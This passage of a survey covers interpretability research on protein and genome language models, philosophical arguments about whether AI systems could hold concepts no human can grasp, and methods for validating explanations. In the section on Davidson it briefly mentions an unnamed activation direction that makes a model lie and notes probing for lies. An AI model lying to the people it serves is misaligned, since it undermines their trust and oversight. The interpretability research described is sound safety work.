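A match is weaker evidence of exactly what a feature tracks. Three features matched the barrel-shaped part of one family of proteins, the TonB-dependent receptors. One was specific to that family, with an F1 of 0.998. The others scored 0.793 and 0.611 and were active on similar barrels in many other proteins, so "barrel" would be a better label for them. Swiss-Prot annotations can also be too coarse. Three features for kinases, a large family of enzymes, were each most active in a different part of the same binding site.

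Simon and Zou showed that the model uses some of these features by increasing their activations. Collagen has the amino acid glycine (G) at every third position. Simon and Zou gave the model the sequence MGPP, then a hidden letter, then PP, and turned up three features for this repeat at the G only. The model became more likely to predict another G at the hidden position, three places later. Features that respond to any glycine affected only the position where the researchers turned them up. The sequences that activate either kind of feature would all contain glycine, so the intervention helps distinguish labels that are easy to confuse from examples alone.

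### Features without a match

Fewer than 20% of the features across layers matched a Swiss-Prot concept. To describe more of them, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, together with their Swiss-Prot records. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. For a random sample of 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. The quality of a feature's description was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept.

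This suggests that many unmatched features have an ordinary description. But the test only involves predicting a feature's peak activation in each protein, so a description could score well without identifying the right part of the protein. Both steps also use Swiss-Prot records, which include free text as well as the 433 concepts. A feature that depends on something missing from those records would probably get a poor description or one based on a correlated property. One feature that could not be labeled from Swiss-Prot responds to a "hexapeptide beta helix", a structure that already has a name.

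Simon and Zou's clearest result is that they found a missing annotation. Feature 939 is active on one amino acid in the *Nudix box*, a motif that binds metal ions. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature had a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. When Simon and Zou looked up the remaining protein's gene in InterPro, another database, they found a reference to a Nudix motif. They found a missing peptidase S1 domain annotation the same way.

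Both annotations were missing from Swiss-Prot but already present elsewhere. InterPro lists the Nudix motif as present in the protein, but this doesn't confirm that the motif is at the position the feature marks, and Simon and Zou did not check the position in the laboratory. Another feature may mark undiscovered sites where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but Simon and Zou say that this needs further validation.

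Comparing features with only one database makes them look more novel than they are. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) later used more than 20 sources of annotations and also compared the local structures of proteins that activate the same feature.

### Comparing features with laboratory measurements

A feature doesn't need a name to be tested against an experiment. In *deep mutational scanning*, a laboratory makes many versions of a protein, each with a small change, and measures how well each one works. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, compared autoencoder features from a larger ESM-2 model with 177 existing scans. A single feature, used for every scan, had a modest median rank correlation of 0.36 with how much each position mattered. Picking the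 best of 40,960 features separately for each scan gave 0.41, but with so many features to choose from, that figure is partly due to chance.

Hou and colleagues also worked with measurements of how stably 412 protein domains fold. On 70% of the domains, they selected 1,404 features that helped predict how mutations affect stability, then used only those features to make predictions for the other 30%. The median correlation with the measurements was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for the unmodified model on the full set. Nobody had to describe what the 1,404 features have in common. Some of them could be impossible to put into words, but the test shows only that together they carry information about stability, which is a familiar concept. The measurements came from earlier laboratory experiments, and the researchers evaluated the more stable proteins they designed only on a computer.

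Their unmatched features include many candidates for new motifs. Of the 40,960 features, 6,421 were active in coherent stretches of 5 to 30 amino acids, a typical length for a motif, but only 146 features closely matched one of the 270 known motifs they tested. The difference overstates how many motifs are undiscovered. Their autoencoder has an extra penalty that encourages neighbouring amino acids to share features, so the coherent stretches are partly a product of the method. About 400 of the features respond almost exclusively to a single amino acid. Another feature matched 17 motifs because all 17 are at the end of the protein chain. If the list had contained only one of these motifs, the feature would have looked like a detector for it.

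*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* finds features associated with a high melting temperature in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some of these features mark known stabilizing elements such as disulfide bonds. Others mark amino acids whose role nobody had characterized, and these may point to an undiscovered fact about stability. A laboratory could test this by changing each of these amino acids and measuring the melting temperature again.

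### Evo 2

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, trained the genome language model Evo 2 on DNA from all domains of life. The company Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the version with 7 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) describes features for protein-coding DNA, for RNA molecules that help to build proteins, and for the coils (α-helices) and sheets in folded proteins. The features for coils and sheets are impressive because Evo 2 receives only DNA letters, and these structures form only after a cell translates the DNA into a chain of amino acids and the chain folds.

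All of these are textbook concepts, and the choice of examples favoured them. Goodfire focused on this layer because its features initially looked the most biologically interesting. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* shows features that correspond to known concepts and ranks them by how accurately they classify those concepts. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* also used known annotations, and found that Evo 2's features matched them better than raw activations did in 42 of 55 tests. Goodfire hopes such work will reveal "previously hidden biological knowledge", but its announcement doesn't identify any.

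One of the features supposedly detects prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested it independently in *LAMBDA*, using 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the feature scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. The feature was cleanly active on prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. "Prophage" is therefore a useful label, but less exact than Goodfire's examples suggest.

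Lindsey and colleagues also looked at what happens when models flag something that isn't in the annotations. At least two of the models they tested agreed on 305 regions that did not overlap any listed prophage. The researchers reviewed all 305 by hand, looking for genes that a virus would need, such as those for its head and tail:

| Verdict | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely virus | 22 |
| Possible virus | 92 |
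| Weak signs of a virus | 113 |
| Other mobile DNA | 47 |
| Unlikely to be a virus | 31 |

The 22 likely viruses are probably unlisted prophages. Fewer than half of the regions flagged by ten or more models were likely viruses, so agreement between models was not a reliable guide. Simon and Zou write that apparent false positives "often" indicate missing annotations, but support this with a few selected cases. This review was larger and used different models and a harder task, and only 7% of the unlisted regions were likely to be what the models had flagged. Many of the others were DNA that also moves between bacteria and resembles a prophage.

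### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA sequences that include methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Some of the training data was *cell-free DNA*, short fragments that circulate in the blood, many of them from dying cells. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations to detect Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had it.

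Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines what the classifier relies on. Probes on Pleiades' last layer could recover both the length and the methylation of a fragment. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. It reports that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and that all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to the disease.

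Goodfire also reports that fragment lengths lie along a U-shaped curve in activation space, and that the curve has an unusual shape near 167 DNA letters, a common length for DNA wrapped around a single protein spool. The second claim is hard to evaluate because the post describes the curvature there as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another.

To test the idea, Goodfire built a simple classifier from statistics about fragment length in particular regions of the genome, such as the average. It kept 11 of 2,478 candidates and tested the result on 25 people from a separate cohort:

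| Information used | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire claims that fragment length generalizes better than previously reported biomarkers. The estimates support this, but their intervals overlap widely. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUC by about 0.08. The test also compares the simple classifier's output with diagnoses rather than with Pleiades' predictions, so it is evidence that fragment length is informative about the disease but only indirect evidence that Pleiades uses it.

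Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. It did no laboratory work on a biological mechanism, which it says is beyond the project's scope. It says validation in larger cohorts is under way.

*Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* provides some independent support for the general idea, reporting that fragmentation patterns could be used to detect Alzheimer's disease among 645 older people. That study used several properties of the fragments besides length, so it doesn't confirm Goodfire's 11 statistics or its account of Pleiades.

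Fragment length is an old concept. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* calls it one of the most comprehensively studied properties of cell-free DNA. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared it in 48 people with stroke and 20 healthy people. The review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* discusses fragmentation patterns in neurodegenerative disease. But Medina, Vulpescu and colleagues (2026) describe such analysis as "largely unexplored" outside cancer, which gives Goodfire's claim of novelty some support.

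The link between fragment length and Alzheimer's may therefore have been undiscovered, or at least neglected, when Goodfire found it in Pleiades. It can still be stated in terms any specialist understands. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That is a strong claim, since the test included only 25 people and the mechanism is unknown. The post's description of the method as "hypothesis triage" is more accurate, because studying the model helped the researchers choose which familiar quantity to measure.

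## Whether a machine concept could be beyond every human

Specialists could state the findings from protein and genome models in terms they already had, and players could at least roughly describe AlphaZero's ideas. Nobody has yet found a machine concept that is clearly beyond human understanding. People have mostly argued without data about whether one could exist.

Pierucci and colleagues call a machine-only concept a *xeno-representation*. Their definition requires that no adequate human concept exists, which could mean that people lack one now or that they could never have one. At one point they describe a xeno-representation as a concept that people are incapable of representing, but they also say they do not aim to declare anything permanently unknowable. They contrast xeno-representations with the "alien" research ideas studied by Artiles and colleagues, which scientists are unlikely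 to come up with but can understand once someone states them.

### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues argue that a network has more possible internal distinctions than people have descriptions:

1. At any point in a run, a network is in some internal state, such as a list of activations.
2. Every set of states defines a property. "The refusal direction is above a threshold" picks out one set, and an arbitrary jumble of states is another.
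3. People communicate with finite descriptions, made of words, symbols or code.
4. If there are infinitely many states, there are more sets of states than finite descriptions.
5. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

The fourth step is a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor. All the descriptions can be put in a numbered list, shortest first, with a different state matched to each number. We can then build a set that includes state 1 exactly when description 1 leaves it out, state 2 exactly when description 2 leaves it out, and so on. Each description is wrong about at least one state, so none of them describes this set.

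Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states, and a long enough text could describe any property of those states. Ten units that are each on or off have 1,024 possible states and, counting each set of states as a property, 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. There are only 10²⁰⁰ texts of 100 characters from a 100-symbol alphabet, so at most about one property in 10¹⁰⁸ can have its own text of that length. Texts of 155 characters would be enough to give each property its own, but most of them would just be coded lists of states.

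The argument is sound, but it is about possible properties, and a network uses very few of these. Ten light switches also have 1,024 states and 10³⁰⁸ possible properties, which is no reason to think they have alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept this. They count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks a regularity and affects the model's computation, and they leave it to experiments to determine whether trained models have representations that people lack concepts for.

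Cantor's proof shows that some possible properties have no finite description, but real networks never use those properties. The weights and code that compute a property are themselves a finite description of it.

The number of possible properties would still matter if training picked them at random, since almost all of them have only very long descriptions. But training favours properties that help with prediction, and a property that picks out a random half of the 1,024 states probably predicts nothing. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that networks generalise to new data to the extent that they learn its structure, and that this structure allows a description shorter than the data. Their argument doesn't show that people can name what networks learn, because a description can be shorter than the data and still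 too long for anyone to read. It does show that we learn very little about the properties a network uses by counting the possible ones.

Pierucci and colleagues give better reasons to expect unfamiliar concepts in particular kinds of system. One is that some networks are trained on data from sensors unlike human senses. An electronic nose, for example, records how an array of gas sensors responds over time, and a network trained on these recordings may sort smells in ways that no person perceives. But people can have a concept of something they can't perceive. Physicists have an exact concept of infrared light, for example, though nobody can see it.

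Another reason is that networks trained to cooperate with each other have less need for human categories. Pierucci and colleagues cite Kottur and colleagues, whose agents developed signals that solved their shared task almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela found that agents that started out using human language drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at the task. These findings are evidence of unfamiliar codes rather than unfamiliar concepts, since two agents might use "zq" to mean "blue square".

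Their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that seems about to end but doesn't, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. They suggest that "expectation violation" would describe it only roughly. If such a feature exists, someone who studied enough examples might learn the part of the concept that this label misses, so the feature would show only that people lack a word for the concept, not that they couldn't understand it.

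### The selection argument

Pierucci and colleagues ask why interpretability studies keep finding familiar concepts if networks could represent so much else. They call this a "Fermi paradox", after the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of alien civilizations. They answer that researchers use tools that can only find concepts people already know. Probes need labelled examples, Network Dissection needs a list of concepts, and even researchers who find features without labels usually judge those features by whether they can name them.

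Suppose one network has 100 features, all of them nameable, and another has the same 100 plus 900 that nobody could name. A researcher who trains probes for the 100 familiar concepts will succeed on all 100 in both networks, so she cannot tell from these results which network she is studying.

This is a good argument against inferring from successful probes for human concepts that a network thinks like a person. It applies less to research that measures what the named concepts leave out. In the network that adds modulo 113, the five waves explained nearly all of the output scores. People recognized most of the widely shared dimensions that Mahner, Lam and colleagues extracted from vision models, but often failed to recognize the less shared ones. Such research therefore reduces the selection problem without removing it.

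The argument also gives no reason to think that the 900 unnameable features exist. The original Fermi paradox is puzzling because there are so many stars that one might expect some to have civilizations. The version about networks has to base that expectation on the huge number of possible representations, which is a poor guide to what training produces. Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect language models to share many human categories, because people wrote the training text and gave the feedback. Without a strong reason to expect alien representations, not finding them isn't much of a paradox.

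### Davidson on untranslatable concepts

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we can't make sense of a set of concepts that is entirely beyond translation. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. Having a set of concepts goes with having a language.
2. A completely alien set of concepts would therefore be a language that is largely true but that we can't translate.
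3. Our grasp of what it is for a foreign sentence to be true depends on translation. "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and the second half of that statement translates the first.
4. We therefore have no clear idea of a language that is true but untranslatable.

Davidson also argued that partial failures of translation don't establish different concepts. To translate speakers at all, an interpreter has to assume they are right about most things. When one sentence then seems wrong, the interpreter can attribute this to an unusual concept or a false belief. A classifier that labels whales "fish", for example, may have a broader concept of fish than biologists do, or it may have the biologists' concept and a false belief about whales.

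In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson's argument by imagining people whose mental age never passes nine. They could not understand general relativity, and a philosopher among them who used Davidson's argument would wrongly conclude that there was nothing there to understand. The objection is strong because it requires only that some minds are more limited than others, as children's are compared with adults'.

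Davidson's argument also applies only indirectly to networks, because an activation isn't a sentence that someone holds true. Researchers can test for a consistent response and an effect on the output without translating anything. These two properties are close to Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept. Biologists have similarly found combinatorial structure in sperm whale calls, although much of what the calls do is still unknown.

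A defender of Davidson could reply that consistent responses and effects don't amount to a concept. The random directions that student models learned in the subliminal-learning experiments had consistent effects but stood for nothing. Showing that something unnamed affects a network is therefore easier than showing that it means something. For safety, showing the effect may be enough, since an unnamed direction that makes a model lie is dangerous whether or not it counts as a concept.

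### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define *alien concepts* as concepts that matter to a model's computation but that people fundamentally cannot understand. They propose a *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, that such concepts are not a serious obstacle. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people have as much time as they need, along with good explanations, memory devices and other tools.

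The idea follows the physicist David Deutsch and uses an analogy with computers. Any universal computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory, so perhaps any mind that can explain things well enough can understand any other such mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this as a conjecture and say they give no arguments for it. They ask others to define the complexity classes and look for a proof.

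It is hard to say what would refute the principle until someone defines the classes. If a class contains only minds that people can understand, the principle is true by definition. If it contains every system that can simulate the others, the principle is probably false, because a system can simulate another without understanding it. For example, a person with enough time and paper could work through a language model's arithmetic and produce a correct answer in Chinese without knowing any Chinese.

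The weak form also depends on how we measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest variance explained. But Gurnee and colleagues' work on the J-space showed that a small share of the variance can determine a model's answer, so someone could understand 90% of the variance without understanding what determines the answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the causal steps inside a network, can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true. Their argument is a good reason to find out whether the weak form is true, but it isn't evidence for it. Some useful work, such as probing for familiar kinds of lie, doesn't depend on the weak form.

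### A network is a finite program

Nothing in a network is beyond description, because anyone can write down its finite list of numbers and the short program that uses them. This is a simpler argument for optimism, but the description isn't much use to a person. Reading out the 8 billion weights of a model like Steerling-8B at one per second would take about 250 years, and the reader would still not know what any unit was for.

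Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues instead that no set of human-readable rules can fully describe a language model. Cheng reasons that such rules would amount to an *expert system*, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down if-then rules, and that expert systems are much weaker than language models.

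Cheng's argument is weak where it generalizes from the rules that people wrote in the 1980s to all possible rules. A model's weights and code are a set of rules exactly as capable as the model. Cheng could reply that these rules aren't human-readable, but would then need a separate reason why no readable set could match a model, and the failure of expert systems doesn't provide one.

Cheng also argues that skills depend on many continuous quantities that all affect one another, which language can't capture because it is discrete. But astronomers use a few short equations to describe the motion of planets, which continuously pull on one another.

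Cheng also cites a *Complexity Gap Theorem*, under which any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. If the shortest program that reproduces a model's behaviour has a billion characters, then any shorter program must behave differently on at least one input. The theorem doesn't establish how many inputs the explanation gets wrong or whether they matter. The missing part could also be long without being hard to understand. A model that has memorized ten thousand phone numbers needs a long description, but the numbers involve no concept beyond human understanding.

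### Alien content

Some philosophers take alien concepts seriously without claiming that networks have them. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) distinguish two ways an AI's language could differ from ours. It could have *alien content*, meaning that its words or internal states mean things that ours don't. It could also have an alien *metasemantics*, meaning that its words get their meaning in a different way from ours. Eklund takes up the same distinction and points out that both possibilities are separate from the question of whether AI systems really understand language.

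A unit's internal states may not settle what it means. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever draw on *externalism*, the view that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. InceptionV1's car unit responds to windows above wheels, so on most photos its activations fit "car" and "windows above wheels" about equally well. If its meaning depends on what training rewarded, "car" is the better answer, because the training images were labeled as cars. On this view, a unit with strange internal workings could still have an ordinary meaning.

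The abstract of *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics* asks how we could recognize alien contents as contents at all, and calls much of the discussion exploratory. Any candidate xeno-representation raises this difficulty, because a researcher who can't say what a unit means also has trouble showing that it means anything.

Boge, whose work Freiesleben summarises, avoids part of this problem because his functional concept proxies only have to serve some of a concept's functions. He thinks that a network could develop a proxy for a meaningful scientific concept that people haven't learned and may not have access to. Similarly, a compass needle tracks the Earth's magnetic field without having the concept of a field, and sailors relied on compasses for centuries before physicists developed that concept. On Boge's view, people lack a concept of something in the world, and they might get it by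 studying the world instead of the network.

### Can people learn new concepts?

If people can only recombine concepts they already have, some machine concepts could be permanently out of reach. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for a view like this in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He held that to learn what a word means, a learner has to guess its meaning and check the guess against examples. Someone who learns that "glim" means "green or square" must already have been able to think "green or square", so learning the word doesn't let her think anything new. Fodor concluded that the basic concepts from which people build all the others must be innate.

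If Fodor is right, people can learn a machine concept that is built from basic human concepts, but they cannot learn any other kind by guessing and checking. However, he allowed that experience can trigger an innate concept without any reasoning, so examples might still trigger a concept that no definition could convey.

The psychologist Susan Carey disagrees. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), she argues that children gain new concepts by first learning symbols that they don't fully understand. A young child recites "one, two, three, four, five" as a kind of rhyme. She then learns what the first few words mean, one at a time, by linking them to small groups of objects. Eventually she notices that each next word means one more thing, and can then think about exactly seven objects for the first time. Critics return to Fodor's point and reply that a child must already have the idea of "one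 more" to notice this.

Carey's account suggests that researchers could teach people a machine concept by naming it, explaining how it relates to other concepts and then having them learn its meaning through practice. But her examples are concepts that human adults already have. Even if she is right, they show that children can go beyond their starting concepts, not that adults could learn every concept a machine might use.

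### Not yet learned, too long, or impossible

"Beyond every human" can describe three situations. In the mildest, nobody has learned the concept yet. This is the most likely explanation for the AlphaZero ideas that grandmasters struggled to describe. People can learn a concept without being able to state it, as Cheng's own main example shows. Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, has a skill he can't put into words. People could learn a concept like this through better teaching or more practice.

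Other concepts may be *too long to hold in mind*, such as a list of 10,000 plus and minus signs that separates photos of cats from photos of dogs. A person can store the list in a file and have a computer apply it, but can't use it to think. Something similar could happen in mathematics. Pierucci and colleagues discuss OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a version that a computer can check. They ask whether people will increasingly be able to verify results before they understand them.

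The length of a concept's description depends on the vocabulary used, so new vocabulary could make some of these concepts manageable, as describing the inputs as powers of 3 did for modular multiplication. But a shorter description may not exist.

The strongest claim is that a concept is impossible for any human to learn, which is the fourth level of nameability. Failing to teach people a concept is weak evidence for this, because another way of teaching it might work. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether a field of 200 scattered dots contains an odd number of them, and thousands of sorted examples probably wouldn't help, but it takes only a few seconds to explain that you can count the dots and see whether the number is odd. To establish that a concept is impossible to learn, we would need to know what human minds can't learn, for instance from a complete list of Fodor's basic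 concepts, which nobody has.

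## Validating an explanation of a concept that no human holds

Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model that is strongly active on some passages and inactive on others, and nobody can say what those passages have in common. If the direction represents a concept that people lack, the usual checks on an explanation won't work, because each requires someone who already has the concept.

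Checking an explanation against labels requires annotators to have marked the concept in the data. Nobody has marked D's concept, so a method like Network Dissection would return whichever listed concept correlates best with D. Human raters would read 20 passages, see no pattern and call D noise, as the experts did with almost half of the features in one Gemma autoencoder. Plausibility is no better a guide, since a true explanation of a strange concept would probably sound strange. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, warns that evaluations without proper controls can reward plausible explanations that don't help predict a model's behavior.

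It helps to split "this explanation is right" into four claims that researchers can test separately:

1. *Structure*: D is a stable part of the network, not an accident of the data or the tool.
2. *Use*: the network's output depends on D.
3. *Description*: a particular description of D is correct.
4. *Learning*: someone who has studied examples of D has acquired the concept.

Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. For instance, a grandmaster might learn one of AlphaZero's ideas from examples even if nobody has described it well.

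### Structure: does it recur?

If D is stable, researchers who find it with one half of their data should find it again with the other half. Pierucci and colleagues propose similar signs of stability. A candidate should recur across prompts and datasets, keep its geometry when the inputs change in controlled ways, and appear when researchers use a different method. They offer these as a research programme and have not yet applied them to a real candidate.

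Researchers can test whether direction D depends on the accidents of one training run by training a second network from different random weights. They then run both networks on the same text and look for a direction in the second network that is active on the same passages as D. Suppose D is active on 10,000 of a million passages, and each of 16,000 candidate directions in the second network is also active on 10,000. An unrelated candidate would share about 100 passages with D by chance, and the best of 16,000 unrelated candidates would share perhaps 140. An overlap of 6,000 would be strong evidence that both networks learned the same distinction.

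A concept found in several networks could still be an artefact of the tool. If an autoencoder's sparsity penalty produces an "Asia except India" feature in one network, it could do the same in others. Researchers should therefore also look for the concept with a method that has no such penalty.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction, and finds that none meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and only probing clearly passes. But probing doesn't help with D, because nobody can label the examples a probe needs.

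A real concept may not recur across training runs. Two copies of AlphaZero preferred different replies in the Ruy Lopez, so one copy could also have learned a concept that the other did not. A structure that recurs across data in only one network is still worth explaining, but as a fact about that network.

### Use: does it matter more than a random direction?

Adding any large enough vector to an activation will almost always change the output, so researchers have to show that adding D has a stronger or more specific effect than adding random vectors of the same size. Pierucci and colleagues also ask for controls on fluency. If steering with D makes the text incoherent, almost anything researchers measure about the text will change.

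Removing D needs similar care, because setting the projection onto D to zero doesn't necessarily remove the concept. If the projection is about 5 on ordinary passages, setting it to 0 may put the activation in a state the network never normally reaches. Setting the projection to 5 would be a fairer test.

A direction's effect need not make sense to anyone, as long as researchers can measure it. For example, Pierucci and colleagues imagine a direction that raises the probability that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a".

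Researchers who accept effects this odd can easily find one by luck. If they test 10,000 useless directions and each has a 5% chance of passing, about 500 will pass. If they test those 500 on new data, about 25 will pass, and about one of those will pass a third test. Pierucci and colleagues therefore want researchers to choose the direction and the outcome on one set of data, then run a fixed test on another.

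They suggest measuring the result with a *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the observed results if D has an effect of its own, divided by their probability if D only disrupts the network as random directions do. In a simplified case, random directions change which tool a model chooses in 10% of runs, and the rival hypothesis is that D changes it in 30%. If D changes the choice in 5 out of 20 runs, the Bayes factor is 3⁵ × (0.7/0.9)¹⁵, or about 5.6. This is mild evidence that D has an effect of its own, and a few hundred runs would give a much clearer answer.

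Even features that are easy to interpret need this test. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments on artificial languages by Menon and colleagues, in which some autoencoder features matched recognizable properties of the input but had little effect on the network's computation.

### Description: can a reader predict new cases?

A description of D is good if someone who has only the description can predict when D will be active, and what changing D will do, in cases that weren't used to write it. The description could be a phrase, a formula or a short program. The reader must be able to apply it without running the network, so "the passages on which D is active" doesn't count, even though it is always accurate.

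A description can also predict a network's outputs correctly without matching how the network computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the network's. A table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 gives the same answers as a network that has learned to add modulo 113. The table is only behaviourally faithful, because the network computes with sine and cosine waves and nothing in the table corresponds to them.

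The result also depends on who reads the description. The word "lack" made Gemma's answers much shorter, so it did well in Hewitt and colleagues' plug-in evaluation, but a person would not guess that it meant a single sentence. To test a description for human readers, researchers could ask people to sort new passages with it. A second group would sort the same passages using a description of some other feature, to show how well people do by guessing.

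Researchers can make some predictions about D without naming it. They might find that a fixed operation on two known directions gives D, or that D is always closer to one direction than to another. Pierucci and colleagues count such a relation as informative only if it also holds on data that researchers did not use to define it. A relation that passes this test would show where D fits among the network's other representations and rule out many wrong names for it.

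### Learning: does the lesson beat a control lesson?

Someone who has learned a concept should do better on new cases that call for it. But practice of any kind tends to help, so the learner's gain has to be compared with that of someone who studied a *control curriculum*, equally difficult material from the same source that doesn't involve the concept. The effect of the concept is the first learner's gain minus the second's.

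Schut and colleagues ran this comparison for AlphaZero's machine students but not for the four grandmasters, who went from solving 25% of puzzles to 47%. If a control group had gone from 25% to 36%, the concepts would explain 11 of the 22 points. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 310 final-phase puzzles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 36% and 47%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The four grandmasters had only about 50 final-phase puzzles in total. Top players spend a long time on each puzzle, so the larger study would probably need many more players, and weaker ones.

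### Networks with a planted mechanism

Researchers wouldn't know the right answer for a concept that nobody holds, so they can instead check these tests on networks whose mechanism they built themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into transformer weights without training.

One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, what share of the letters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network's activations have 14 entries. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current letter is "x", and one holds the running share. One layer computes whether each letter is "x", and the next averages the results over the letters so far. An interpretability method that works should find these two variables and no others.

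A researcher could also use Tracr to plant a distinction that has no name. Some of Tracr's components work as lookup tables, so she could write a program whose output depends on a variable that is 1 for 13 randomly chosen letters and 0 for the other 13. Good tests of structure and use should detect this variable. If an automatic explainer labels it "letters common in formal words" and that label gets a high score, the scoring method is unreliable.

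Compiled networks are unrealistically tidy because the compiler gives each variable its own subspace of the activations, orthogonal to the others. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions while preserving the computation. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in superposition. Training could in principle produce weights like a compiled network's, but that doesn't mean it often does.

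*Pando* plants a decision tree in a model, so researchers know the exact rule its behaviour follows. It trains some models with faithful explanations of their behaviour, some with unfaithful ones, and some with none. It then scores each interpretability method by how much better the method predicts a model's behaviour on new cases than baselines that see only inputs and outputs. Without such baselines, a method can appear to read a model's internals when researchers could have got the same information by asking the model. The models trained without explanations are closest to the case of a concept that no human holds, because a model may also be unable to explain such a concept.

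Researchers can also test a method on known concepts in a network that trained normally. Before looking for new chess concepts, Schut and colleagues used their method to find directions for labelled concepts and tested those directions on new positions. In one of the layers they later searched, a position with the concept scored at least as high as a position without it 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces are on the board. The figure was 92% for strategic themes and 76% for concepts from the chess engine Stockfish. Strengthening the directions for strategic themes could also make AlphaZero better at puzzles on those themes. These results show that the method can find real concepts, but they provide less evidence about how often it returns a meaningless direction when there is no concept.

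A person could describe any planted mechanism or known concept, so a method that finds these might still miss one that nobody could describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says the field still needs shared benchmarks with known mechanisms, and treats it as an open question whether explanations of a network's mechanism have an objectively right answer.

### Proofs that penalize whatever an explanation leaves out

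An explanation can describe a concept correctly and still miss most of what the network does. Researchers often measure this by removing the parts the explanation doesn't cover and checking how much performance falls. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use a stricter test. They assume that the unexplained parts take the worst possible values, then prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

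In one study, researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. They give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by one gives it about 3.4 times as much attention. For the input 41, 41, 41, 42, the attention weights are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1 : 3.4, so 42 gets about 53% of the attention and contributes most to the output.

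The simplest proof of accuracy uses none of this and runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. The "cubic" proof uses the fact that the network is a sum of three separate paths and that the order of the numbers barely matters, so it has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. The "sub-cubic" proofs also rely on how attention grows with the size of a number.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
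|---|---|---|
| Every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |

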